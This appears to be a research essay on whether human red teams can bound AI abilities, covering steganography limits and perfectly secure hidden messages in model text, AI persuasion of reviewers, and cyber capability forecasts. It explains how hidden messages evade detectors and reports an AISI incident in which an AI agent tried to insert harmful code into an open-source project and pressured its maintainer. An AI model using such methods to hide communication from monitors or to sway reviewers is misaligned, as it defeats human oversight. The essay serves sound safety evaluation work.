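A detector raises a false alarm when it flags an innocent letter, and it misses when it passes a letter with a hidden message. Let a be the false-alarm rate and b the miss rate.

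Whatever method the detector uses, it sorts all possible letters into two piles, flagged and passed. Sorting throws away every difference between letters in the same pile, and losing information can only reduce relative entropy or leave it unchanged. An innocent letter lands in the "passed" pile with probability 1 − a and a letter with a hidden message does so with probability b. The relative entropy between the two sets of verdicts therefore can't exceed the relative entropy between the letters themselves:

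(1 − a) log₂ [(1 − a) / b] + a log₂ [a / (1 − b)] ≤ D(P‖Q).

The course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Binary hypothesis testing* prove this for any test, including one that makes some of its decisions at random. An experienced censor, a committee of linguists and a language model therefore all face the same limit if they decide from the text alone. A warden who searches Alice's cell has other evidence, and so does an evaluator who examines what happens inside a model while it writes.

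Suppose the warden wants at most 1% false alarms and is content to miss half of the cases in which Alice is hiding something. The left side of the inequality is

0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.976 − 0.056 ≈ 0.919 bits.

If each message contributes 0.01 bits and the messages are independent, their relative entropies add up, so n messages contribute 0.01n bits. The warden therefore needs

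n ≥ 0.919 / 0.01 = 91.9,

or at least 92 messages. Stricter demands on the warden, or better hiding by Alice, raise the minimum:

| Relative entropy per message | Messages needed to miss 50% | To miss 10% | To miss 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 10 | 33 | 65 |
| 0.01 bits | 92 | 321 | 650 |
| 0.001 bits | 920 | 3,210 | 6,497 |
| 0 bits | impossible | impossible | impossible |

All of these figures allow 1% false alarms and are minimums, so even the best possible detector may need more. *A Finite-Sample Strong Converse for Binary Hypothesis Testing via (Reverse) Rényi Divergence* (Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito, 2026) restates a classic result that the best possible test compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. In the weather example, this means counting the letters that mention the weather. The warden would need around 400 letters to get 1% false alarms and 50%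 misses, more than four times the minimum of 92. This assumes the warden already knows to look at the weather, whereas a real warden would have to work out what to count.

*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) instead measures the difference by total variation distance, which gives the exact total error of the warden's best test. But Bruno and colleagues point out that total variation doesn't simply add up over independent messages and becomes intractable to compute as their number grows. Relative entropy gives a looser limit that is easy to calculate.

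Under this limit, with a single message at 0.01 bits and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than about 2.7% of hidden messages. That is hardly better than flagging messages at random, which would catch 1%. If experts examine one such message and find nothing, the odds of a hidden message fall by at most about 2% (a factor of 0.973/0.99), however skilled the experts are. Even a search of many messages that met the warden's target of 1% false alarms and 50% detection would only halve the odds if it found nothing.

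### What software can do

The other kind of human bound comes from having people hide the messages. A red team might spend a month inventing ways to get messages past a detector, and the evaluators might then assume that a model could do no better than the team's best scheme.

Theory undermines this assumption, because perfect hiding is possible in principle. Wang and Moulin proved that perfectly secure schemes can carry hidden information at a steady rate if the symbols of the innocent text are independent and follow a known distribution. In earlier perfectly secure schemes, the rate fell towards zero as messages got longer. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extended perfect security to sources where each symbol can depend only on the ones just before it. It also proved that some assumption about the source is necessary, because the computation can become infeasible without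 one.

For a long time these results had little bearing on practice. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, explain that a sender needs to know the distribution of innocent material to achieve perfect security, and nobody knows the exact distribution of digital photographs. Every practical scheme for hiding messages in photographs is therefore imperfect, so the sender has to limit how much they hide. If the relative entropy per image grows with the square of the amount hidden in it, which is typical for small amounts, a sender who uses 100 times as many images can hide only ten times as much in total at the same risk of detection. Barni and colleagues call this the square root law.

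Text from a language model is different because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so anyone who can run it can compute the exact distribution of its text. *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023) describes how de Witt and colleagues used this to demonstrate perfectly secure steganography in synthetic audio and in text from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The theory also shows which perfectly secure procedures transmit the most information.

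Human inventiveness is the wrong measure in this setting. A person with suitable software can reach a relative entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. If a human red team works without such software and its best scheme leaks 0.5 bits per message, that figure reflects the team's methods, and anyone who runs the software will do better. The team's skill and effort hardly matter, because it never tried the one approach that reaches zero.

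Perfect security still requires that the recipient have a way to read the message. It also guarantees only that the text is indistinguishable from ordinary text from the same model, so a warden who expects Alice to write her own prose would be suspicious of text that reads like GPT-2. And a warden can stop a message without detecting it. Wang and Moulin distinguish a passive warden, who only reads messages, from an active one, who also alters them. For example, an American wartime censor once changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

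### A model without software

These results concern a person or model that can run special software. A model that can only write text has a harder job. It has to keep its prose natural, keep the hidden content correct and use a scheme that the intended reader can decode, all while doing its visible task. It also can't normally look up the exact probabilities of its own words, which the software relies on. In the GPT-2 demonstration, the model supplied the innocent text, but a separate program hid the messages, which GPT-2 couldn't have done by itself.

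Neither the theory nor the demonstration settles how well current models can hide messages unaided, so that has to be tested. The distinction between working with and without tools matters less for agents, since an agent with permission to run code is in much the same position as a person with software. An evaluation that forbids tools measures the model's unaided ability, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about the same model with a command line.

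Humans are a more sensible comparison when the model hides messages without tools, because people without software also have to write natural prose while encoding a secret. A human team's best result would still be only a lower bound. A model has read far more text than any person and might exploit patterns too slight for people to notice. Two copies of one model also share all their training, which might let them settle on a scheme with less prior agreement than two strangers would need. If the model has either advantage, the human team's tests would miss it, and the team would have no way of knowing.

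### Codebreaking as indirect evidence

Models have recently become very good at a related skill, breaking ciphers. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, an AFP story in The Straits Times from October 2026, reports that the release of the latest general-purpose models led to dozens of new solutions to historical ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people had used AI to crack most of them since mid-September.

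One was a letter of 1809 to Marshal Marmont, one of Napoleon's commanders, giving the positions of French and allied armies. Carter Church, an AI engineer who needed to learn very little about codebreaking for the task, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one low-resolution scan, and it solved the letter in six hours. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* describes how. The letter has about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds, and common letters of the alphabet have several interchangeable signs. Astra found a partial key online that a historian had catalogued under a different general's name. The key gave the meaning of 33 signs, which covered about a third of the letter, and Astra worked out the rest from there.

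Astra also solved a German radio message of 27 November 1918, according to Hackaday's *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally* (2026). French codebreakers had broken this type of cipher during the war, but some intercepted messages remained unread. The key was one that historians thought the Germans had introduced in December. The decoded text describes the movements of a British ship near Sevastopol, which match the position of HMS Canterbury on those dates.

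These ciphers had gone unsolved for generations, but that doesn't prove Astra is more skilled than the best codebreakers. Church thinks AI mostly brings persistence, and says many such ciphers sit unattended because historians have more important problems. As with the old flaw in OpenBSD, nobody knows how hard anyone had tried. The partial key is better evidence of an advantage in breadth, because Astra connected the letter with a table that nobody had linked to it.

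Codebreaking suits models because the answer is easy to check. Church called the solution "mechanically testable", and a rough count supports this. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of the 155 signs stands for one of 26 letters, which gives 26¹⁵⁵ possible keys, or about 2⁷²⁹. Even if the regularities of French accounted for only 2 bits per letter, the share of random 1,300-letter strings that make sense would be about 2⁻²⁶⁰⁰. Multiplying the two gives an expected 2⁻¹⁸⁷¹ unrelated keys that produce readable French by accident, so a codebreaker who gets a coherent letter about troop positions can stop looking.

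Unlike someone who solves a cipher, someone who invents a hidden code can't confirm that it worked. Alice can check that Bob would be able to read her message, but she can't check that no warden will ever notice it. If the warden stays silent, he may have missed the message or he may be waiting for the next one. Even if her scheme evades every detector she knows, another may catch it. Solving ciphers is therefore at most weak evidence that a model could hide messages well. It shows patience and skill with symbols, which would help, but not the ability to judge what a careful reader would find odd.

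It also doesn't show that models would make good wardens. Church knew that the letter contained a secret because it was written in strange signs. A warden starts with a pile of ordinary-looking letters, most or all with no hidden message, and has to decide whether there is anything to decode.

The evidence on detection comes mostly from images, where machines overtook human designs some time ago. Barni and colleagues track how well detectors found a single hiding method, with the amount of hidden data held fixed. Detectors improved from 2011 to 2016 because researchers gave them much larger sets of statistical features, and again in 2017 and 2018 because neural networks learned directly from examples. An evaluator who certified the method as undetectable in 2011 would have shown only that the detectors available then could not find it.

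### What to measure instead

A human red team's result is a useful bound on a model's ability to hide messages only when neither the people nor the model can run software and evaluators want to compare the two against one particular detector. Once software is available, the human result no longer bounds the model's ability. Evaluators would do better to measure properties of the text, choosing the property based on how much freedom the model has in what it writes.

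For narrow outputs, the natural measure is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify which output the source produced. Perfectly hidden messages can't carry more information than this, and *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* shows that they can come arbitrarily close to it. Suppose a model sorts emails into four folders, with 97% going into the first and 1% into each of the others. The entropy is

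0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.24 bits per email.

To leak a 128-bit password without changing how often it uses each folder, the model would have to sort about 530 emails. No sender, however clever, could do it with fewer. If someone can also check which folder is correct for each email, the model has less freedom and would need more emails.

The same entropy calculation gives a true upper bound for ordinary prose, but the bound is too high to be of much use. If a writer has one bit of free choice per word, a 500-word report could carry up to 500 hidden bits with perfect security, almost enough for four such passwords.

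The remaining quantities are relative entropy and the amount of information that gets through. Evaluators could ask a model to hide known messages in its text and record how many bits the intended reader recovers. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) uses a standard measure for this, mutual information, which is the average reduction in the reader's uncertainty about the message. The evaluators would also run their strongest detectors on a mixture of these texts and innocent ones. They could then use the earlier inequality in reverse, to get a minimum relative entropy from a detector's error rates. If a detector has 1% false alarms and 50% misses on single messages, the relative entropy must be at least 0.919 bits, so the model's scheme is at least that detectable no matter who is looking.

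A detector that fails to find hidden messages proves much less than one that succeeds, because a better detector may exist. To put an upper limit on detectability, evaluators need to know the probability distributions of text with and without hidden messages, and they rarely know both. A developer can compute the probability of every word its model writes, but those probabilities already include the effect of any habit the model has of hiding messages. The developer would also need to know how the same model would write if it were not hiding messages.

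The unit of measurement also matters. Wang and Moulin criticise one of Cachin's definitions for long texts, which counts a scheme as perfectly secure if its relative entropy per symbol falls towards zero, even if the total grows without limit. For example, if the total is 0.01 bits times the square root of the number of words, a million-word text has a relative entropy of only 0.00001 bits per word but 10 bits in total, which is enough for a good detector to be nearly certain that the text contains a hidden message. Evaluators should therefore report the total relative entropy over everything a warden would see, along with the number of hidden bits that got through.

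## Can models persuade reviewers better than people can?

A model that can't hide a flaw in its work might still talk a reviewer into approving it. A human-set bound on this would rest on how often people playing the model get reviewers to accept bad work. Whether such a bound would hold depends partly on the audience:

- Members of the public have opinions on questions with no agreed answer, and little reason to check what they read.
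- Judges weigh arguments about a question that has a right answer, but they have no way to look it up.
- Expert reviewers can check work against evidence, for example by running the code or going back to the data.

Most experiments on AI persuasion use members of the public. Safety reviews rely on judges and expert reviewers, whom researchers have studied much less.

### Champion debaters against chatbots

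The best evidence on persuading the public comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It covers four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and each persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between the participants they talked to and the control group. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and two versions of Claude Opus, were told to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked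 best in earlier research.

AI moved people by about 13 points on average, and every group of humans did worse:

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
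| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human persuaders were serious opponents. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed over three weeks. The debaters, who also chose the topics, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The best persuaders in each group won up to £1,000, and most also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI.

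AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who initially disagreed with a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that the group averages hid a few brilliant individuals. They estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and the highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average in the same experiments. A debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so the method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which lowers the highest ones. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

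The models beat the best individual experts, at least in this setting. Whether they would beat a team is less clear, because each person worked alone. A red team could write its arguments together beforehand and paste them in, whereas the experiment's platform blocked pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply.

Even so, the results contradict the earlier prediction that persuasion would be the last skill at which models passed people. The experiments began in October 2025, the same month that Nasr and colleagues called people the most effective attackers of defended models. The models had no practice conversations of their own to learn from, but they had their training text and instructions that drew on other people's experiments.

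### Why the debaters lost

The coaching tool let 43 of the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Their deficit against the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

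Limiting the AI's speed and reply length made much more difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' speed and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. That interval excludes a gap of 4 points, so the result was close to a real tie.

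Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from delivering more information in the time available. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed to human speed. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. When the AI was slowed, people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell most. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell about half as much.

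The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. A 54% increase amounted to only 1.6 extra claims per conversation, so the coached debaters made about 4.6, yet they tied with an AI that made about 12. The AI lost 4.2 points when it went from 37 claims to 12. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers use for claims, the difference between 12 and 4.6 should have put the debaters about 3.6 points behind the AI. Either each of their claims was more persuasive or they had some other strength that the count doesn't measure.

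In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, telling the AI to be brief halved the length of its messages and cut its claims by about a third, with no detectable loss of effect. Forbidding it to use facts or reasoned counterargument did make it less persuasive. The brevity result doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation, because on the same logarithmic scale, losing a third of the claims should reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points. The margin of error on a similar comparison in the study was about 4 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a loss of that size.

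False claims worked about as well as true ones, which is more worrying for reviewers. In the debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

### Donations, and what was left months later

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

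Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is very unlikely to be due to chance. The canvassers were also typing to strangers, which may not be how professional fundraisers work best. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that voice, video and face-to-face conversation may give different results.

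Most of the change in opinion wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

How long persuasion lasts matters a great deal for elections and much less for review. A reviewer approves a change to a program only once, and changing their mind ten months later may not undo the damage.

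### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that gives a very different impression of AI persuasion from laboratory studies. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

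Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point (0.034 standard deviations), and the one open conversation moved it by 21 (0.36 standard deviations). Chatbots can't force people into a debate about economic policy, so Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence so far that the laboratory results carry over to the real world.

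The covert chatbot may have failed mostly because it had to wait for its users to bring up the subject, which gave it few chances to argue. A model whose work is under review doesn't have to wait, because the reviewer can't do the job without reading what it wrote. In that respect, review is more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of covert argument.

Unlike both groups, reviewers expect a hostile model to mislead them, which should make them more resistant, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Just the Facts*, warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9 points. However, the study could have missed a reduction in the effect of as much as 6 points. The participants also had nothing to lose by being persuaded, and the AI was arguing for the truth.

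### Judges who have only the arguments

A hostile model would often have to argue for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how well models do this with 3,996 Americans, each of whom discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models were allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. They could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

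Truth did have some advantages. Arguments against the conspiracy produced more very large changes of mind than arguments for it, and a later correction could undo the effect of the arguments for it. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. To set an upper limit on how persuasive a hostile model could be, an evaluator can't count on the model being told to stay accurate or refusing to help.

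In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true after a single AI had argued for an answer chosen at random. When the AI disagreed with what a judge already believed, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. It fell most among judges who started out with mainstream scientific views, from 65.5% to 52.6%, because an AI that disagreed with them was usually wrong.

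Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran similar tests on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Across five experiments, they collected 507 decisions from judges with no expertise in the subject, using arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5. When two copies of the model argued opposite sides, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When the judges heard from a single advocate, which they could question, their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

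The single-advocate result doesn't show whether the judges were persuaded. The advocate argued for the right answer half the time, so accuracy would have been 50% if every judge had adopted its answer, and would have stayed at 51.25% if every judge had ignored it. The observed 48.75% is consistent with either. Measuring persuasion requires knowing how often judges gave up a correct answer when the advocate was wrong, which average accuracy doesn't show.

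None of these three studies had human persuaders, so they don't show whether a person would have misled the judges less often. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) did compare a model with people, but on debating motions with no correct answer. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates, and five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the verdicts, which is about even, and ranked 6th of the 21 debaters on average score.

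That puts the model above the typical expert and below the best. It scored higher than people mainly on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and about the same on most measures of substance. Current models would probably do better, since models have improved a lot since 2024. The raters always heard a skilled opponent answer the model's points, while a reviewer reading a model's explanation of its own work normally doesn't.

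### Experts with the evidence in front of them

There is little evidence on expert reviewers. Researchers do not seem to have run the obvious experiment, in which a model and a human red team each argue for flawed work before specialists who have the tools to check it.

The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial at Anthropic, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin). Fifty practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of working out what causes what) used an AI coding agent to analyse a dataset and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. The agent then made the best honest case for its option.

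Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean it had no influence, even though they had the data, tools and training to disagree. A coin flip also set the agent's preference for the final recommendation, but the agent's influence there was much smaller and could have been chance. By then, however, the four earlier decisions had already largely shaped the recommendation. The agent's preferences on those four were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

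Few participants seem to have noticed the agent's influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The participants were also working with the agent rather than reviewing its work, and they might have followed a human colleague just as often. The trial is therefore weak evidence of whether experts would accept something they could show to be false. It is better evidence about judgment calls that checking can't settle. A reviewer examining the four decisions one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them, even though together they largely determined the conclusion.

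Older research on professionals also gives reason to doubt that experience alone protects people from undue influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. In another study, a manipulated asking price influenced estate agents with seven to nine years' experience as strongly as it influenced students, though the agents mostly denied it while the students admitted it. No one was arguing with these professionals, so the studies are about undue influence more broadly than persuasion by argument.

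Knowing more about an issue does seem to reduce the AI's advantage a little. In the debater experiments, its lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But these were all members of the public, so the results give little support for extending the trend to specialists.

A model's main advantage is the number of claims it can make, but whether this works on a reviewer who checks them probably depends on how much time the reviewer has. Suppose a reviewer has an hour and needs five minutes per claim, enough for 12 checks. If one claim is false, the reviewer is sure to find it in a case that rests on 12 claims, but has only a 32% chance in a case that rests on 37, picking claims at random. But if each claim has a 10% chance of being false, 12 checks will turn up at least one falsehood 72% of the time,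 whether the case contains 12 claims or 37. Making more claims would then not protect the model from a reviewer who rejects the work at the first false one. It helps most when few claims are false and the reviewer can't tell which ones matter.

### Two cases from code review

In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that an AI agent in a cyber test had tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and had put social pressure on its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, an expert who could inspect the code, refused.

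The maintainer's refusal is reassuring but weak evidence, because after one failure the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of success is still 95%. The agent was trying to solve a hacking exercise and had not been asked to persuade anyone, so its attempt may have fallen well short of the best a model could do. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

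Staying vigilant is harder when there is more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average developer proposed 44.3 code changes a month, up from 21.2, and the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. The share of changes later reversed did not rise.

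That is some evidence that AI-written code can get through review in large quantities without an obvious drop in quality. It isn't evidence that reviewers can resist persuasion, because nobody had instructed the models to slip anything past them. Teams also reverse a change only after noticing a problem, so counting reversals misses undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain, as He and colleagues point out.

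The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to about 84%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, roughly nine times as many went in without any human review as before.

A red-team exercise that measures persuasion would normally give reviewers time to read the work. Suppose people playing the model get 5% of flawed changes past those reviewers. At a company where 32% of changes have no human reviewer, a model no more persuasive than the red team would get about 35% of flawed changes past the humans if the flaws were spread evenly. The 5% figure would therefore understate how many flawed changes get past human review, though automated review might catch some of them.

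## How long does a human-set bound last, and what can extend it?

A bound that holds for one model may fail for the next, so evaluators need to estimate roughly how long it will last. For attacks on software, the best available guide is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the hours a human expert needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its usual form the curve is

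chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ],

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon is also not a sharp cut-off. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore be reliable at some attacks well beyond its horizon.

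### The trend in cyber tasks

AISI applies this method to a set of self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

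Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. With no token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

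Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, got similar results from 291 tasks and a study of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of task models can complete has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months when measured from 2024. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts about three hours. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex had the same success rate on tasks that take 10.5 hours.

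The two studies agree more closely on doubling times than on horizons. Peters (2025), an earlier version of the Lyptus study, found a doubling time of about 5 months but a horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025. Going from 6 minutes to three hours in about eight months would mean doubling every seven weeks, much faster than either study's trend. Most of the jump must come from the change in method, since the earlier study gave models one attempt and had weaker human timings.

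In July 2026 AISI published estimates with larger token budgets. For frontier models, the 80% horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 2-hour estimate is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six longest tasks, but a fitted curve can give that result if a model fails some shorter tasks, and AISI also used a different fit.

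The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disagrees that the latest models were a sudden jump. It points out that in early 2025 researchers predicted models would score 87% on a software engineering benchmark in early 2026, and were about right. Both views could be correct, since the forecast concerned general programming and AISI's tasks concern hacking, but a human-set bound would not last long in either case.

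### Forecasting the end of a bound

Suppose five experts spend four weeks attacking a system, or about 800 hours in total, and a model can already do 12-hour tasks. If a horizon h doubles every D months, it reaches H hours after

D × log₂(H/h) months.

Here log₂(800/12) ≈ 6.1 doublings. At 4.7 months each, that takes about 28 months, and at 8 months each about 48. Counting from spring 2026, the bound would expire in late summer 2028 or spring 2030. Other starting points give other answers:

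| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings to 800 hours | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (AISI's longest task) | 8 months | 6.1 | 48 |
| 12 hours (AISI's longest task) | 4.7 months | 6.1 | 28 |
| 10.5 hours (Lyptus, 10 million tokens) | 5.7 months | 6.3 | 36 |
| 14 hours (AISI, 50 million tokens) | 2.9 months | 5.8 | 17 |

The 2.9 months in the last row is 4.7 divided by 1.6. AISI didn't publish a doubling time for the larger budget, so the figure assumes the doubling time at the smaller budget was still 4.7 months.

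Errors in the starting horizon move the date less than errors in the doubling time. METR (2026) estimates that its choice of tasks often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is one doubling, or about five months. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by six, so the choice between 4.7 and 8 months moves the date by 20 months.

A bigger problem is that 800 hours is the team's combined working time, not the length of a single task. METR says that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. No member of the red team worked for more than 160 hours, so if they worked separately, the longest task any of them completed took 160 hours at most. That is 3.7 doublings from 12 hours, or 18 months at the faster rate. If the team made 50 separate attempts of two days each,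 the relevant length is 16 hours, which the model reaches in two months and can then repeat for 50 attempts of its own.

Token limits also make the forecast too long. Starting from 14 hours and doubling every 2.9 months, a model would reach 160 hours in about 10 months, in early 2027. An attacker also doesn't need an 80% success rate, since repeated runs can make up for a lower one.

Other errors could make the forecast too short. AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones with automatic scoring. Missing data on long tasks, including AISI's shortage of human timings, could make the forecast too short or too long. In January 2026, METR went from 14 to 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but as of March it had none over 30 hours. Every forecast in the table therefore extends the trend far beyond the tasks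 anyone has measured.

AISI's experience suggests erring toward a shorter estimate of how long a bound will last. Zero Energy took slightly longer to build than one doubling time at the February rate, and it was beaten sooner than the institute had expected.

A smooth trend also poorly predicts whether a model will manage any particular attack. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the new tasks each model unlocks are hard to predict. A forecaster might know almost exactly how many of a hundred attacks next year's model will manage without knowing which ones, and a single attack can make a bound fail. The dates above are therefore more useful for deciding when to repeat a test than how long to trust its result.

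The bound lasts a little longer if it is meant to cover attackers outside the leading companies. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Even seven months is only one and a half doublings at the February rate.

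### Stronger red teams

Giving the human team AI tools is the obvious way to extend a bound. This assumes that people with a model attack at least as well as the model does alone, which may be false. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that the language models of 2025 gave people no statistically significant benefit on offensive cyber tasks, and that participants almost never succeeded at the harder challenges. A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the models of April 2026 had made such attacks much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

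The comparison shows that a team's tools can go out of date as quickly as its skills. If evaluators want to bound what a new model can do, the team needs to work with that model rather than its predecessor. Because the comparison mixes two generations of models, it doesn't show that the people were holding the AI back.

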